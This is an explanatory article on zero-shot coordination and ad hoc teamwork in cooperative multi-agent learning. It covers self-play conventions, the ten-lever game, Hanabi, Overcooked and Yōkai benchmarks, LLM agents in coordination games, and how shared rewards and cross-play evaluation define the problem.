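# Zero-shot coordination within ad hoc teamwork: shared rewards and cross-play evaluation

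## Why agents trained together fail with strangers

Zero-shot coordination is the problem of building artificial agents that cooperate well with partners they have never trained with, when every agent receives the same reward. Researchers study it mostly in cooperative games, motivated by cases such as self-driving cars from different makers that meet on one road. *A Survey of Ad Hoc Teamwork Research* (Mirsky, Carlucho and colleagues, 2022) classes it as a special case of ad hoc teamwork, the wider problem of building an agent that can join unfamiliar teammates without prior coordination. The difficulty arises because agents are usually trained by practising with each other until they score well, and agents trained this way are often useless as partners for anyone else.

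Ad hoc teamwork is a broader problem than zero-shot coordination, and its name is older. In *Ad Hoc Autonomous Agent Teams*, Stone, Kaminka and colleagues (2010) challenged AI researchers to build an agent able to "efficiently and robustly collaborate with previously unknown teammates" on tasks to which each of them can contribute. Their opening example is a bicycle accident in a foreign park, where several strangers run to help. The strangers share a goal, but they don't all speak one language, and nobody knows who has a phone or has learned first aid. Stone and colleagues framed the problem as designing a single agent, because its designer doesn't control the teammates. If a teammate plays a fixed strategy, the agent should learn that strategy and play the *best response*, the behaviour that earns the most reward with that particular partner.

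Ten years later, Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) named the zero-shot problem in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*. They considered several designers who independently build agents that must cooperate in games not yet specified. The designers cannot coordinate beforehand on how their agents will play, so Hu, Lerer and colleagues asked, "what learning rule should these designers agree on?" A learning rule is a procedure that takes a game and returns behaviour for it. Explaining why the obvious procedure is a bad answer requires some formal definitions.

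### One reward, several partial views

A *policy* is the rule an agent uses to choose actions from what it has seen and done so far. The *return* is the total reward over one play of the game, often with later rewards counted slightly less. Reinforcement learning methods find policies by trial and error. The agent acts and receives observations and rewards, and the algorithm shifts the policy towards actions that led to higher returns.

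The standard model for several agents with a common goal is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process (*Dec-POMDP*). At each step $t$, the world is in a state $s_t$, which the agents may see only in part. Agent $i$ receives an observation $o^i_t$, adds it to its own history of observations and actions $\tau^i_t = (o^i_0, a^i_0, \dots, o^i_t)$, and draws an action $a^i_t$ from its policy $\pi^i(a \mid \tau^i_t)$. The state and the agents' combined actions $\mathbf{a}_t$ determine the reward $R(s_t, \mathbf{a}_t)$ and the probability of each possible next state.

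The reward carries no index $i$. There is one number per step and every agent receives it, which is what "fully cooperative" means in this literature. For two agents, the quantity they jointly try to maximise is the expected return

$$J(\pi^1, \pi^2) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^t R(s_t, \mathbf{a}_t)\right],$$

where the expectation averages over chance (the shuffle of a deck, say) and $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. $J$ takes a pair of policies. It assigns no value to $\pi^1$ alone, so "how good is this agent?" has no answer until someone supplies the other half of the pair.

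### What self-play optimises

In *self-play*, the training algorithm controls both players and adjusts both policies to maximize $J(\pi^1, \pi^2)$. Self-play has produced superhuman players of chess, Go and poker. Agents in those games also meet opponents they never trained with, which raises the question of why strangers don't cause the same failure there.

Agents trained together fail with strangers partly because cooperative games lack a safeguard found in two-player zero-sum games, where different equilibria are interchangeable. Bard, Foerster and colleagues (2019) explain in *The Hanabi Challenge* that in such a zero-sum game, a player can take its part from one equilibrium while the opponent plays its part from another, and neither loses by it. An opponent's mistakes can only help the player. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) give a small example in *On the Utility of Learning about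 Humans for Human-AI Coordination*. In their competitive game tree, the agent plans for the worst and expects 3 points, but gets 7 when the human errs. In the cooperative tree, it heads for the branch worth 8, trusting the human to do the same, but when the human goes the other way, both get 1, the worst outcome available.

Cooperative agents can fail together even when neither makes a mistake, because a cooperative game often has many optimal joint policies that are incompatible with each other. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of two robots that must swerve left or right to avoid a collision. Either choice works if both robots make it. But a training run can end with left or right depending only on its random seed, so robots from separate runs crash half the time.

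Run A maximises $J(\pi_A^1, \pi_A^2)$ and run B maximises $J(\pi_B^1, \pi_B^2)$. Neither objective includes $J(\pi_A^1, \pi_B^2)$, the return when an agent from run A is paired with one from run B, a pairing researchers call cross-play. Both runs can therefore reach their maximum whatever the cross-play return is.

The two runs have learned different *conventions*, ways of acting or signalling that work only if the partner follows them too. *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions in Humans and AI Agents* (Fukushima and Puphal, 2026) restates the philosopher David Lewis's notion of a convention as a self-sustaining regularity that settles a coordination problem among several alternatives. It is self-sustaining because once both partners swerve left, neither gains by changing alone, so further training doesn't push them away from that choice, even if they reached it by accident.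 A team is better off for having agreed on a convention, but in self-play each run settles on one independently of the others.

### The ten-lever game

Hu and colleagues reduced this problem to a game with a single move. Two strangers face the same ten levers, and each pulls one without communicating. If they pull the same lever they receive a reward, and otherwise they get nothing. In the first version, the reward is 1 for every lever. The players share no labels for the levers, so they can't use a rule like "take the first one". The best they can do is choose at random and match one time in ten, for an expected return of 0.1.

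Now lower the pay of one lever to 0.9 and leave the other nine alone.

Self-play solves this version when agents play with their training partners. During training, the expected reward for pulling a lever is its reward multiplied by the chance that the partner pulls it too. A lever that happens to start out slightly more likely to be pulled is therefore worth more to both players, so both choose it more often until they pull it every time. Nine levers give the maximum reward of 1, and a run that maximises $J$ settles on one of them, never on the odd lever, which gives less. But the nine are interchangeable, so two separate runs settle on the same one with probability 1/9, and Hu and colleagues put the expected return between strangers at 0.11. Two agents that always pull the odd lever get 0.9, even if they were trained separately.

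Could some mixture do better? Take any policy that treats the nine equal levers alike. It pulls the odd one with some probability $q$ and spreads the remainder evenly. When both players use it, the expected return is

$$0.9\,q^2 + \frac{(1-q)^2}{9}.$$

At $q = 0$ this is 0.11 and at $q = 1$ it is 0.9. It first dips to about 0.10 near $q = 0.11$, so players who lean slightly towards the odd lever do worse than players who never choose it, and they have to commit to it to gain.

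Hu and colleagues ran the game with 30 random seeds. The self-play agents earned 1.0 with their training partners but failed with agents from other runs. The researchers also tested Other-Play, their proposed learning rule, in which an agent practises with randomly relabelled versions of its partner. Agents trained this way earned 0.9 in both settings. Oddly, making one lever worse in the original change to the game raised the reward strangers can expect from 0.1 to 0.9, because it gave them a way to tell the levers apart.

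The odd lever is not the right choice against every partner. A partner trained in self-play never pulls it, so an agent that does earns zero. The best response to an unknown self-play partner is to pull any one of the other nine, for an expected return of 0.11. Treutlein and colleagues use this to separate the older problem of ad hoc teamwork from the newer one of zero-shot coordination. An agent trained as a best response to a collection of self-play agents would choose at random among the nine levers, and if two designers both trained their agents this way, the agents would again match only one time in nine. The odd lever is the better choice only if a designer expects the other side to have planned for strangers too. Even a weak expectation is enough. If the partner otherwise pulls one of the nine at random, the odd lever has the higher expected return once the chance that the partner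 pulls it exceeds about 11 per cent.

### The same failure in language models

The lever game may be unrepresentative, since real agents usually have labels to go by. Agents built on large language models read a description of the game in words, which could supply the shared reference point that the levers lack. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) tested this on a set of small games.

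In the Cat and Dog game, the first player sees an animal that the second must name. The pair gains 10 points for a correct guess and loses 10 for a wrong one. The first player can switch a light on or off without losing points, or give up 5 points to remove the wall that hides the animal from the second player. Either player can also end the game for a small reward. The light can mean cat when on or dog when on, and players who share either code earn 10. Strangers with opposite codes lose 10, so if their codes match half the time, they average 0, while removing the wall would guarantee them 5.

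The leading models that Hayler and colleagues paired averaged well below 5. In one recorded game, Gemini 3 Pro's reasoning as first player stated that neither code was inherently preferable, but it still chose light-on for cat. GPT-5.2, as second player, treated light-on for dog as the natural reading. Two much smaller models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, usually removed the wall. More capable models don't reliably do better. More reasoning effort made Claude Opus 5 remove the wall more often, but the newer GPT-5.6 Sol removed it far less often than GPT-5.2.

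Labels sometimes helped agents coordinate, but they also gave agents more to disagree about. In another game, the agents converged on alphabetical order and scored almost perfectly. In Cat and Dog, a similar habit of putting things in order split them. Some agents ranked "on" before "off" and paired the cat with light-on, while others read off and on as 0 and 1 and paired the cat with light-off. The same habit would also split agents working in different languages, since *Hund* comes before *Katze* in German but "cat" comes before "dog" in English. Hayler and colleagues also built a lever game in which one lever gives a slightly higher reward, 1.01, and another is marked with a big red arrow. Claude Opus 4.5 chose the arrow in all six runs, while Gemini 3 Pro reliably chose the higher-reward lever.

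### Three games for testing

Most of the evidence on zero-shot coordination comes from games much larger than these, and three of them recur.

**Hanabi** is a card game for two to five players, who can see everyone's hand except their own. The deck has 50 cards in five colours, numbered 1 to 5, and the team tries to build one ascending stack per colour. On each turn, a player plays a card, discards one, or spends one of eight shared tokens on a hint, which points out all the cards of one colour or one number in a teammate's hand. Discarding recovers a token. The tokens run out long before hints could identify every card, so players have to convey more than a hint literally contains. A player told that a single card is red may reasonably infer that it is playable, because the teammate had little other reason to mention it. Each stacked card scores a point, for a maximum of 25. Three misplays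 end the game. Under the rules that Bard and colleagues follow, the team then scores zero, but many papers credit the cards already stacked, so it is worth checking which rule a published score uses.

Fukushima and Puphal measured how much play relies on convention by computing, for every card played, the chance of failure given only the literal content of the hints. Human players of all skill levels, in games logged on a public website, failed 26 percentage points less often than this calculation predicted. For agents trained to interpret past moves only by their literal content, the difference was under 2 points.

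Self-play agents also learn conventions of this kind, but the conventions differ between training runs. Bard and colleagues found one agent that used colour hints to mark a partner's fourth card as safe to discard, and another that used the choice of colour to indicate which card to play. Agents with mismatched conventions score poorly together. Hu and colleagues' self-play agents averaged 23.97 with their training partners but 2.52 with agents from other runs of the same method.

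**Overcooked**, which Carroll and colleagues built for research, is a simplified version of a video game about a shared kitchen. Two cooks move around a small grid, put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps, then dish up the soup and serve it. Each cook has six actions: moving in four directions, standing still, and "interact", whose effect depends on what the cook is facing. Every soup served gives both players 20 points, and their score is the total after 400 steps. The five layouts range from a cramped room, where the cooks mostly need to avoid bumping into each other, to a circuit, where passing onions across a counter helps. Both players see the whole kitchen, but each has to work out what the other intends to do, such as whether they are about to fetch the plate.

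Agents trained together can also fail with strangers because they get stuck in situations they didn't meet in training, so a low cross-play score in Overcooked doesn't by itself show that their conventions clash. In *OvercookedV2*, Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) trained ten self-play agents on each layout. In the circuit layout, the agents averaged 163 with their own partners and 59 with each other's. When the researchers repeated the self-play training with episodes that started from a much wider range of kitchen situations, the averages rose to 184 and 140. Most of the original shortfall therefore came from agents getting stuck in unfamiliar arrangements of cooks and onions, not from clashing conventions.

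**Yōkai** is the newest of the three tests. *The Yōkai Learning Environment* (Ruhdorfer, Bortoletto and colleagues, 2026) introduced it because Hanabi had little room left for improvement. The best method there now scores 24.47 with agents from other runs and 24.48 with its own partners. In Yōkai, players must group face-down cards by colour, with sixteen cards in the full game and nine in the version that current agents can learn. On each turn, a player looks privately at two cards, moves one, and then either turns up a hint card or places one on the table. A hint may show several colours and need not be true. Nobody sees the whole board, so players have to read each other's moves. If a partner looks at two cards and slides one next to the other, the cards probably match.

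Instead of taking a turn, a player may declare the game over, and most of the available points come from doing so early. If the cards are correctly grouped, the team scores 5 for each hint card still face down, 2 for each one turned up but not placed, and 1 for each correct hint, less 1 for each wrong hint. With two players and nine cards there are four hint cards, so a win that uses all of them correctly is worth 4 and the maximum is 20. A team that stops before the cards are correctly grouped gets nothing, or a small penalty in the version used for training. To stop at the right moment, a player has to be confident about what their partner's moves meant. Ordinary self-play agents averaged 7.5 with their training partners on the nine-card game and 1.6 with agents from other runs, even with a memory aid that kept every card they had looked at visible to them. Five people without that aid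 averaged 5.7 over 25 games, which is well above 1.6, though the sample is small.

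## Deciding whether a problem is zero-shot coordination

Before testing agents with unfamiliar partners, researchers have to decide whether the problem is zero-shot coordination or ad hoc teamwork more generally. The choice determines which partners belong in the test, and sometimes which behaviour is correct. In the lever game, for example, the best agent for one kind of partner earns no reward with another kind. Researchers disagree about how to tell the two problems apart. Some look at the rewards, others at how much the agent may learn during play, and others at what the partners' designers were aiming for.

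### What ad hoc teamwork assumes

Mirsky and colleagues define ad hoc teamwork by three assumptions: no prior coordination, no control over teammates, and a common objective.

"No prior coordination" means the agents cannot assign roles, agree on signals or train together before the task begins. The agent's designer may still know a lot about the teammates, for instance from an expert who has worked with them. The teammates may also already know each other. The survey's running example is drop-in football, a spontaneous match in which some or all of the players are strangers. A player who sees that a teammate is fast can guess that she would make a good striker and play accordingly.

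"No control over teammates" means the agent can't choose its teammates' policies or ways of communicating. It can influence them, because they may react to its actions or even learn during the match, but it can't decide how they react or learn.

The assumption of a common objective allows teammates to have goals of their own, or even completely different reward functions, as long as these don't conflict with the common task. In the football example, a forward's contract might pay extra for goals and a midfielder's for assists. Mirsky and colleagues still count both as working for the team. That seems generous, since a bonus for scoring gives the forward a reason to shoot when a pass would be better.

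### Identical rewards as the dividing line

Mirsky and colleagues define zero-shot coordination as the case in which the teammates' behaviour comes from a reward function that always gives every agent the same reward. To test for it, researchers train several populations of agents, each in its own run, under the same fully cooperative set-up, and then score an agent with partners from a different population. Problems in which the teammates have different reward functions are still ad hoc teamwork but not zero-shot coordination.

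This definition is easy to apply, but it separates the two problems less well than it seems to. Stone and colleagues introduced ad hoc teamwork with the example of a bicycle accident, in which the strangers' interests are "perfectly aligned". The test they proposed also uses a single score for the whole team, so no agent needs a reward of its own. To compare two candidate agents, the evaluator draws a team that can reach some minimum score from a pool of possible teammates. The evaluator then removes one member at random and has each candidate fill the gap in turn. After many draws, the candidate with the higher total score is the better ad hoc teammate for that pool.

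Mirsky and colleagues acknowledge that mixed objectives extend Stone and colleagues' 2010 formulation of ad hoc teamwork. If identical rewards make a problem zero-shot coordination, then much of ad hoc teamwork as first formulated qualified ten years before the term "zero-shot coordination" existed.

### A best response or a common rule

Hu and colleagues, who coined the term "zero-shot coordination", distinguished it from ad hoc teamwork without relying on rewards. They wrote that an agent in ad hoc teamwork usually has to learn about its teammates during the interaction, whereas in pure zero-shot coordination it has no time to update the policy it learned in training. They also assumed that the partners' designers had prepared them to work with strangers too, so an agent doesn't have to do well with arbitrary self-play teams. Neither side gets any data on how the other behaves.

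Treutlein and colleagues keep the assumption about partners and argue that it changes what counts as a solution. Ad hoc teamwork, in their account, comes down to finding a best response to a given distribution of partners. If $\mathcal{D}$ is that distribution, the designer looks for the policy that achieves

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\rho \sim \mathcal{D}}\left[J(\pi, \rho)\right].$$

The partners $\rho$ stay the same whatever policy $\pi$ the designer tries. In zero-shot coordination, the designers look for a learning rule $\sigma$, and both agents come from it. If $A$ and $B$ are independent runs of the rule on the same game, the aim is

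$$\max_{\sigma}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi_A, \pi_B \sim \sigma}\left[J(\pi_A^1, \pi_B^2)\right].$$

Any change to $\sigma$ changes the agent and its partner together. (The rule can't simply be "pull lever three", since the designers share no labels.)

The lever game, with its nine levers that pay 1 and an odd one that pays 0.9, shows how far apart the two answers can be. These are the expected returns for two agents with three kinds of partner:

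| Agent | Self-play partner | Partner choosing at random among the nine | Partner pulling the odd lever |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses at random among the nine | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0 |
| Pulls the odd lever | 0 | 0 | 0.9 |

If an evaluator ran the 2010 test with a pool of self-play agents, the agent that chooses at random would score 0.11 and the agent that pulls the odd lever would score 0. With a pool of agents that pull the odd lever, the ranking would reverse, with scores of 0 and 0.9. The rewards are identical in both tests, so the evaluator can't tell from them which agent is better.

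If both players choose at random among the nine levers, or both pull the odd one, each is playing a best response to the other, so a designer who takes the partner as given has no reason to change. Designers who can recommend one rule to both players would choose the odd lever, for a reward of 0.9. Hu and colleagues call a set of learning rules a *meta-equilibrium* if no player gains by being the only one to switch rules. Zero-shot coordination is partly the problem of choosing between such equilibria.

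An ad hoc teamwork pool can include agents designed to coordinate with strangers. Cui, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi*, describe the goal of ad hoc teamwork as playing well with any high-scoring self-play policy, and argue that this fails in Hanabi because few such policies are suited to coordinating with outsiders. But Stone and colleagues had a wider pool in mind. They expected early work to use teammates that don't know they are on an ad hoc team, and wanted later work to include some that do. Zero-shot coordination can therefore be tested as ad hoc teamwork, but its designer must also decide which rule both sides should follow, which is already settled when the pool is given.

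### How much adaptation "zero-shot" allows

An agent with a fixed policy can still respond to its partner, because the policy takes the history of play into account. Cui and colleagues allow agents to adapt to each other in a long episode, but only within that episode. Treutlein and colleagues likewise note that optimal policies for zero-shot coordination often introduce conventions during play.

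Suppose the same two players play the lever game for ten pulls and see each other's choice after every pull. One is a self-play agent that never changes lever. The other starts at random among the nine, then copies whatever its partner last pulled. Its expected reward is 0.11 on the first pull and 1 on each of the next nine, for a total of 9.11. Starting with the odd lever instead would earn 9, so the first choice hardly matters when the player can observe this partner.

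If both players start at random among the nine and copy each other, they swap levers until the game ends unless they match on the first pull. Their expected total is 1.11. If each instead tosses a coin after every mismatch to decide whether to stay or copy, and stays put once they match, they can expect about 8.2. Two players who open with the odd lever and stay there get 9. So even when agents can adapt, the right way to adapt depends on how the partner adapts. Stone and colleagues made the same point about repeated games, warning that even the simplest ones become hard to analyse once the teammate also adapts.

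Papers disagree on whether a zero-shot agent may adapt within an episode. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) requires only that agents cooperate with new partners "without additional training". *CooT* (2025) describes zero-shot methods as not adapting to the interaction at all, and calls its own method few-shot because the agent uses what it saw in earlier episodes with the same partner. The most practical rule is to allow adaptation within an episode and forbid it across episodes, because an evaluator can clear an agent's memory before each episode but can hardly stop a policy with memory from reacting to its partner.

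### How the term has widened

By 2022, some authors no longer separated zero-shot coordination from ad hoc teamwork. *Ad Hoc Teamwork in the Presence of Adversaries* (2022) treats the terms as mostly synonymous, using "zero-shot coordination" for the reinforcement-learning side of ad hoc teamwork. In *Efficient Generation of Diverse Cooperative Agents with World Models*, Loo, Trivedi and Meghjani (2025) write that the original definition of zero-shot coordination required test partners trained with the same algorithm. They add that later work also allowed human partners and agents trained in other ways, which brought it closer to the problem that Stone and colleagues had posed. They adopt this wider definition.

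*ZSC-Eval* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), a toolkit for such tests, also uses the wider meaning. It treats zero-shot coordination as a generalisation problem, in which an agent learns with a limited set of partners and must then cooperate with unseen ones. To get varied test partners, the toolkit trains some agents on the game's reward plus a private bonus for certain events, while the other player receives only the game's reward. Mirsky and colleagues' definition would exclude these partners because their behaviour doesn't come from identical rewards, even though the test scores the pair on one common return.

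Nigam, Parikh and colleagues (2026) use the broadest definition in *Zero-Shot Coordination in Ad Hoc Teams with Generalized Policy Improvement*, a paper on a method called GPAT. They define zero-shot coordination as ad hoc teamwork without online learning. The agent first trains with a few given teams and then joins a new one, whose members follow fixed policies the agent doesn't know. These teammates may be people or agents trained for another task, and they may play badly by the team's own standard.

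GPAT trains one policy for each team it is given and stores them all. At every step with a new team, it estimates how valuable each action would be under each stored policy, and takes the action with the highest estimate. The difficulty is that those estimates assume the old teammates. If an old teammate used to collect all the yellow objects, for example, the stored values count on someone doing so again. Nigam and colleagues therefore recalculate them with *difference rewards*, which credit the agent only with its own contribution:

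$$\Delta r = r(s, \mathbf{a}) - \mathbb{E}_{b}\left[r(s, \langle \mathbf{a}_{-i}, b\rangle)\right].$$

The second term is the average reward the team would have received if the agent had chosen some other action $b$ while its teammates acted as they did. When a teammate picks up an object, the team earns 1 but the agent's share is 0.

In the main experiment, two agents collect red, orange and yellow objects on a grid, and the team gains 1 for each. The agent trained with one teammate that collected red objects and another that collected orange ones, and was then paired with a teammate that collected yellow. To do well, it had to combine what it had learned with both earlier teammates. GPAT scored 7.76, compared with 8.09 for an agent trained directly with the new teammate, 6.44 for the best single stored policy, and 6.00 for one policy trained with both earlier teammates. When the stored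 policies contained nothing useful for the new teammate, GPAT fell to 5.64, below both alternatives. In Overcooked, it scored 218, compared with 33 for the next best method and 608 for an agent trained with the new teammate.

These experiments show how little the definitions have in common. The teammates in the collecting game learned from rewards for their favourite colours, and some also from penalties for other colours, so their rewards differed from the team's. The teammates' designers also didn't prepare them to work with strangers. The experiments fail both Mirsky and colleagues' definition and Hu and colleagues', and count as zero-shot only because the agent does no learning after it meets the new team. Nigam and colleagues are stricter about this than Cui and colleagues, and say that a method that first watches a teammate to work out its type isn't truly zero-shot.

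Some work on ad hoc teamwork has moved towards shared rewards. *JaxAHT* (2026), a software library for ad hoc teamwork, describes the field as studying "the fully cooperative setting" and models this setting as a Dec-POMDP, with a single team reward. Its basic objective is the agent's average return over a set of unseen partners. With two players, this is the same objective that *ZSC-Eval* calls zero-shot coordination.

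Some papers still use the narrower meaning. Hayler and colleagues assume that agents are trained independently, that the trained agents don't communicate or adapt to each other, and that the only prior agreement is on a learning rule that isn't specific to the game. *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (2026) looks for algorithms that coordinate across independently trained populations whose designers share only the algorithm. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) leaves ad hoc teamwork for later, as a natural next step once zero-shot performance improves.

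Whether zero-shot coordination is a special case of ad hoc teamwork therefore depends on what ad hoc teamwork includes. If it includes teammates with different rewards, as in the survey, the claim is true by definition. If it always has a shared reward, as in *JaxAHT*, identical rewards no longer distinguish the two. And if zero-shot coordination means finding a rule for both sides, calling it a special case obscures what makes it different. A workable compromise is to use "zero-shot coordination" for any problem with identical rewards, separately trained partners and no practice together, and to state separately whether the partners' designers also expected their agents to play with strangers. Without that statement, readers of a test report can't tell whether 0.11 in the lever game is the best possible score or a failure.

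### When one designer controls several agents

All of these definitions assume that each designer supplies one agent, but a car maker puts thousands of cars on the road, and they meet each other as well as cars from other firms. *N-Agent Ad Hoc Teamwork* (Wang, Durugkar and colleagues, 2024) extends the problem to cover this case. The designer controls $N$ of the $M$ agents in a team. The problem is ordinary ad hoc teamwork when $N = 1$ and ordinary cooperative training when $N = M$.

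A small game shows why training one good agent and copying it isn't enough. Three players each choose 0 or 1, and the team wins if exactly one of them chooses 1. Suppose first that the designer controls one player, while each of the others chooses 1 a third of the time. If the controlled player chooses 1, the team wins when both others choose 0, which has probability 4/9. If it chooses 0, the team wins when exactly one of the others chooses 1, which also has probability 4/9. Since both choices win equally often, training may produce an agent that chooses 1 every time.

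A team with two copies of that agent always loses. The best policy for two identical copies that choose independently wins only 4/9 of the time. If the designer instead gives the two agents different roles, so that one always chooses 0 and the other always chooses 1, the team wins whenever the third player chooses 0, which happens 2/3 of the time.

Wang and colleagues found much the same in larger games. In a pursuit game and four StarCraft battles, agents trained in groups of varying size performed well more consistently than copies of an agent trained as the only controlled player. A designer who controls several agents must both coordinate them with each other, which can be done in training, and prepare them all for unfamiliar teammates.

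### Four questions for classifying a problem

The disputes above reduce to four questions. The answers to the first two determine whether a problem is zero-shot coordination, and the answers to the last two determine what kind of agent to build.

1. Does every agent receive the same reward at every step? If not, the problem is at most ad hoc teamwork, and if the agents' goals conflict with the common task, it isn't even that.
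2. Can the agent practise with this partner, or carry over anything from earlier episodes with it? If so, the problem is ad hoc teamwork with learning. Reacting to the partner within one episode is compatible with zero-shot coordination.
3. Who built the partners, and for what? If they come from the agent's own training run, they aren't strangers. If their designers also expected strangers, the task is to find a learning rule that suits both sides. Self-play agents, old programs and people call for a best response instead.
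4. What does the designer know about how the partners behave? Records of their play make it possible to train against a model of them. With no records, the designer has to rely on the structure of the game or on guesses about likely partners.

**Drop-in robot football** is ad hoc teamwork in its original form. Stone and colleagues imagined a match at RoboCup, the annual robot football competition, in which robots from different groups play as one team without their programmers coordinating beforehand. If goals are the only reward, all teammates receive the same reward, and the opposing team counts as part of the environment. A robot that notices there is no goalkeeper and takes the role is adapting within the episode. A single match with new teammates could therefore count as zero-shot coordination in the wider sense. But research groups usually build robots to play with their own teams,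 so a designer should prepare for a broad mix of teammates and not assume they were built to play with strangers. If individual players also received bonuses, the reward would no longer be shared, and the problem would be ad hoc teamwork only.

**Cars from rival firms** are used by both Hu and colleagues and Hayler and colleagues to motivate zero-shot coordination, but the cars may not share a reward. Each serves its own passengers, and two cars at a narrow gap may both prefer to go first. The problem qualifies if the designer models only a part of driving where the interests coincide, such as avoiding a collision that would be equally bad for both. Each firm then has to expect its cars to meet unfamiliar ones, and the firms could agree on general principles without sharing code, which comes close to what Hu and colleagues had in mind. However, they also assumed that neither side has data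 on the other, and firms whose cars share a road can collect plenty. Each firm also runs a fleet, so the problem with several controlled agents arises here too.

Pairing two Hanabi bots can be the clearest case of zero-shot coordination. Both players receive the same score, and the evaluator can clear their memories between games. If two designers use the same learning rule, train separately and then pair the resulting bots, the problem is zero-shot coordination even in the narrow sense. With other partners it may not be. Cui and colleagues ran one test with agents from five separate runs of their own method and another, which they called ad hoc play, with bots that follow distinct conventions. One of those bots tends to give hints by number and was trained with Other-Play, itself a learning rule designed for playing with strangers. The other received an extra reward for colour hints early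 in its training. They also used a bot that imitates human moves from 208,974 recorded games. All these pairings use the same rules and shared score, so the game alone doesn't determine which problem an evaluator is studying.

**A household robot with a new user** is usually ad hoc teamwork. The robot's designer can write down a reward for helping the user, but the user's behaviour doesn't come from that reward, and the user may care about things it leaves out. The robot will also have weeks to learn the user's preferences, such as where to put the cups. An evaluator could still run a zero-shot test by pairing the robot with a new user each time and using success at their first task together as the common score. No one designed the user to fit a learning rule, so the robot needs to respond well to how people actually behave. Data from earlier users would help it do that more than an agreement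 with other robot makers would.

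## Checking that all agents share one reward

Researchers assume identical rewards because this makes failed pairings easier to interpret. When two agents receive the same reward at every step, neither can gain at the other's expense. If both do well with their training partners but badly with each other, either their policies are incompatible or the pairing produced situations that one of them never encountered in training. If their rewards differ, the pairing may also fail because each agent holds out for the outcome that gives it more reward.

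A shared reward also makes every jointly optimal pair of policies a *Nash equilibrium*, meaning that no player gains by changing policy alone. Suppose $(\pi^1, \pi^2)$ has the highest possible expected return $J$. Player 1's return is $J$ itself, so if player 1 could gain by switching policies, the switch would raise $J$ above its maximum, which is impossible. However, a Nash equilibrium need not be jointly optimal. In the ten-lever game, two agents that both pull the odd lever are in equilibrium, but they earn 0.9 instead of the maximum of 1.

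The proof does not cover how separate players find the same optimum. A planner who controls both agents can treat the game as a single-agent problem with joint actions. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, points out that this preserves the best achievable value but loses the information about which of several optimal joint actions each agent will choose for itself.

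### The Battle of the Sexes

The Battle of the Sexes is the standard example of a coordination problem with conflicting interests. Two players want to spend the evening together, but the first prefers concert A and the second prefers concert B. They choose without communicating. The first number in each cell is the first player's payoff.

| | Second player picks A | Second player picks B |
|---|---|---|
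| First player picks A | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| First player picks B | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |

Both matches are equilibria, but the first player's designer prefers A and the second player's designer prefers B. Both agents get 0 if each insists on its own favourite or if each gives way to the other, so an evaluator can't tell from the score alone whether they were too stubborn or too accommodating. In a third equilibrium, each player picks its favourite two thirds of the time and has an expected payoff of 2/3, which is less than either would get from a match on the other's favourite.

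If both players instead receive the sum of the two payoffs, either match gives each player 3 and a mismatch still gives 0, so neither designer cares which concert the agents attend. The remaining problem, which zero-shot coordination studies, is getting agents from separate self-play runs to choose the same concert. They will do so only half the time, for an average payoff of 1.5.

Summing the agents' payoffs creates a different game. An agent trained on the sum will choose an outcome worth 1 to its owner over one worth 2 if the total is higher. That may be reasonable for two robots in one warehouse, but two rival firms would have to agree to it.

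### Why unequal rewards need two scores

When agents share one reward, a single number describes each pairing in a cross-play table. If their rewards differ, each cell needs one number per player, because an average can hide one player's low return. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) uses a version of the Battle of the Sexes in which one match gives the players 4 and 1 and the other gives them 2 each. The first match looks better on average, 2.5 against 2, although the second player gets half as much from it. Reporting only the tested agent's return can also hide a partner's low return. *A Minimax Approach to Ad Hoc Teamwork* (Villin, Kleine Buening and Dimitrakakis, 2025) averages the returns of the agents under test and leaves out their partners'. If the tested agent were the first player in the game above, its score of 4 wouldn't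 show that its partner got 1.

No single formula for combining the two numbers is obviously right. The first match has the higher total, and the second has the higher minimum. Choosing between the matches with a fair coin that both players can see gives the highest product of expected payoffs, 3 × 1.5 = 4.5. Stastny and colleagues call such formulas *welfare functions*. They scored each pairing by whichever of their chosen welfare functions rated it highest, so a pair could get a perfect score by doing well on any of them.

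The experiments used repeated games and separately trained agents. In games with one obvious cooperative outcome, such as the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, the agents usually cooperated in cross-play even though each had its own reward. In games with several reasonable outcomes that favoured different players, scores fell slightly when both agents had trained on the same welfare function and sharply when they had trained on different ones. Different rewards therefore reduce cross-play scores most when there are several good outcomes and the players disagree about which is best.

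Stastny and colleagues also built agents that could switch welfare functions when a partner seemed to follow a different one. These agents failed to coordinate only when they shared no welfare function. But if one agent accepts either of two welfare functions and its partner accepts only one of them, both end up following the partner's. A high joint score can therefore come from one agent always conceding to the other, which can't happen when their rewards are identical.

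### Choosing between equilibria

In game theory, *equilibrium selection* is the problem of deciding which equilibrium to play. Treutlein and colleagues describe zero-shot coordination as equilibrium selection among the optimal policies of a fully cooperative game. In other games, the players may also disagree about which equilibrium is best.

In 1988, John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten proposed a general procedure that selects an equilibrium from the structure of the game. It ignores how the players and actions are labelled, much as designers in the lever game must do without shared labels. Treutlein and colleagues note that the procedure would be infeasible to compute for large games. *General Social Agents* (2025) applied a slightly modified version to 1,500 small games and obtained a single prediction for 1,487 of them. According to the same paper, no criterion for choosing between equilibria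 is universally accepted.

Two common criteria for choosing between equilibria are *payoff dominance*, which selects the equilibrium that is better for everyone, and *risk dominance*, which selects the one that is safer when the partner's choice is uncertain. They conflict in the stag hunt. Two hunters who hunt the stag together get 4 each, a hunter who hunts it alone gets 0, and a hunter who hunts a hare gets 3 whatever the other does. Both do better by hunting the stag together, but against a partner who decides by tossing a coin, hunting the stag yields 2 on average and hunting a hare yields 3.

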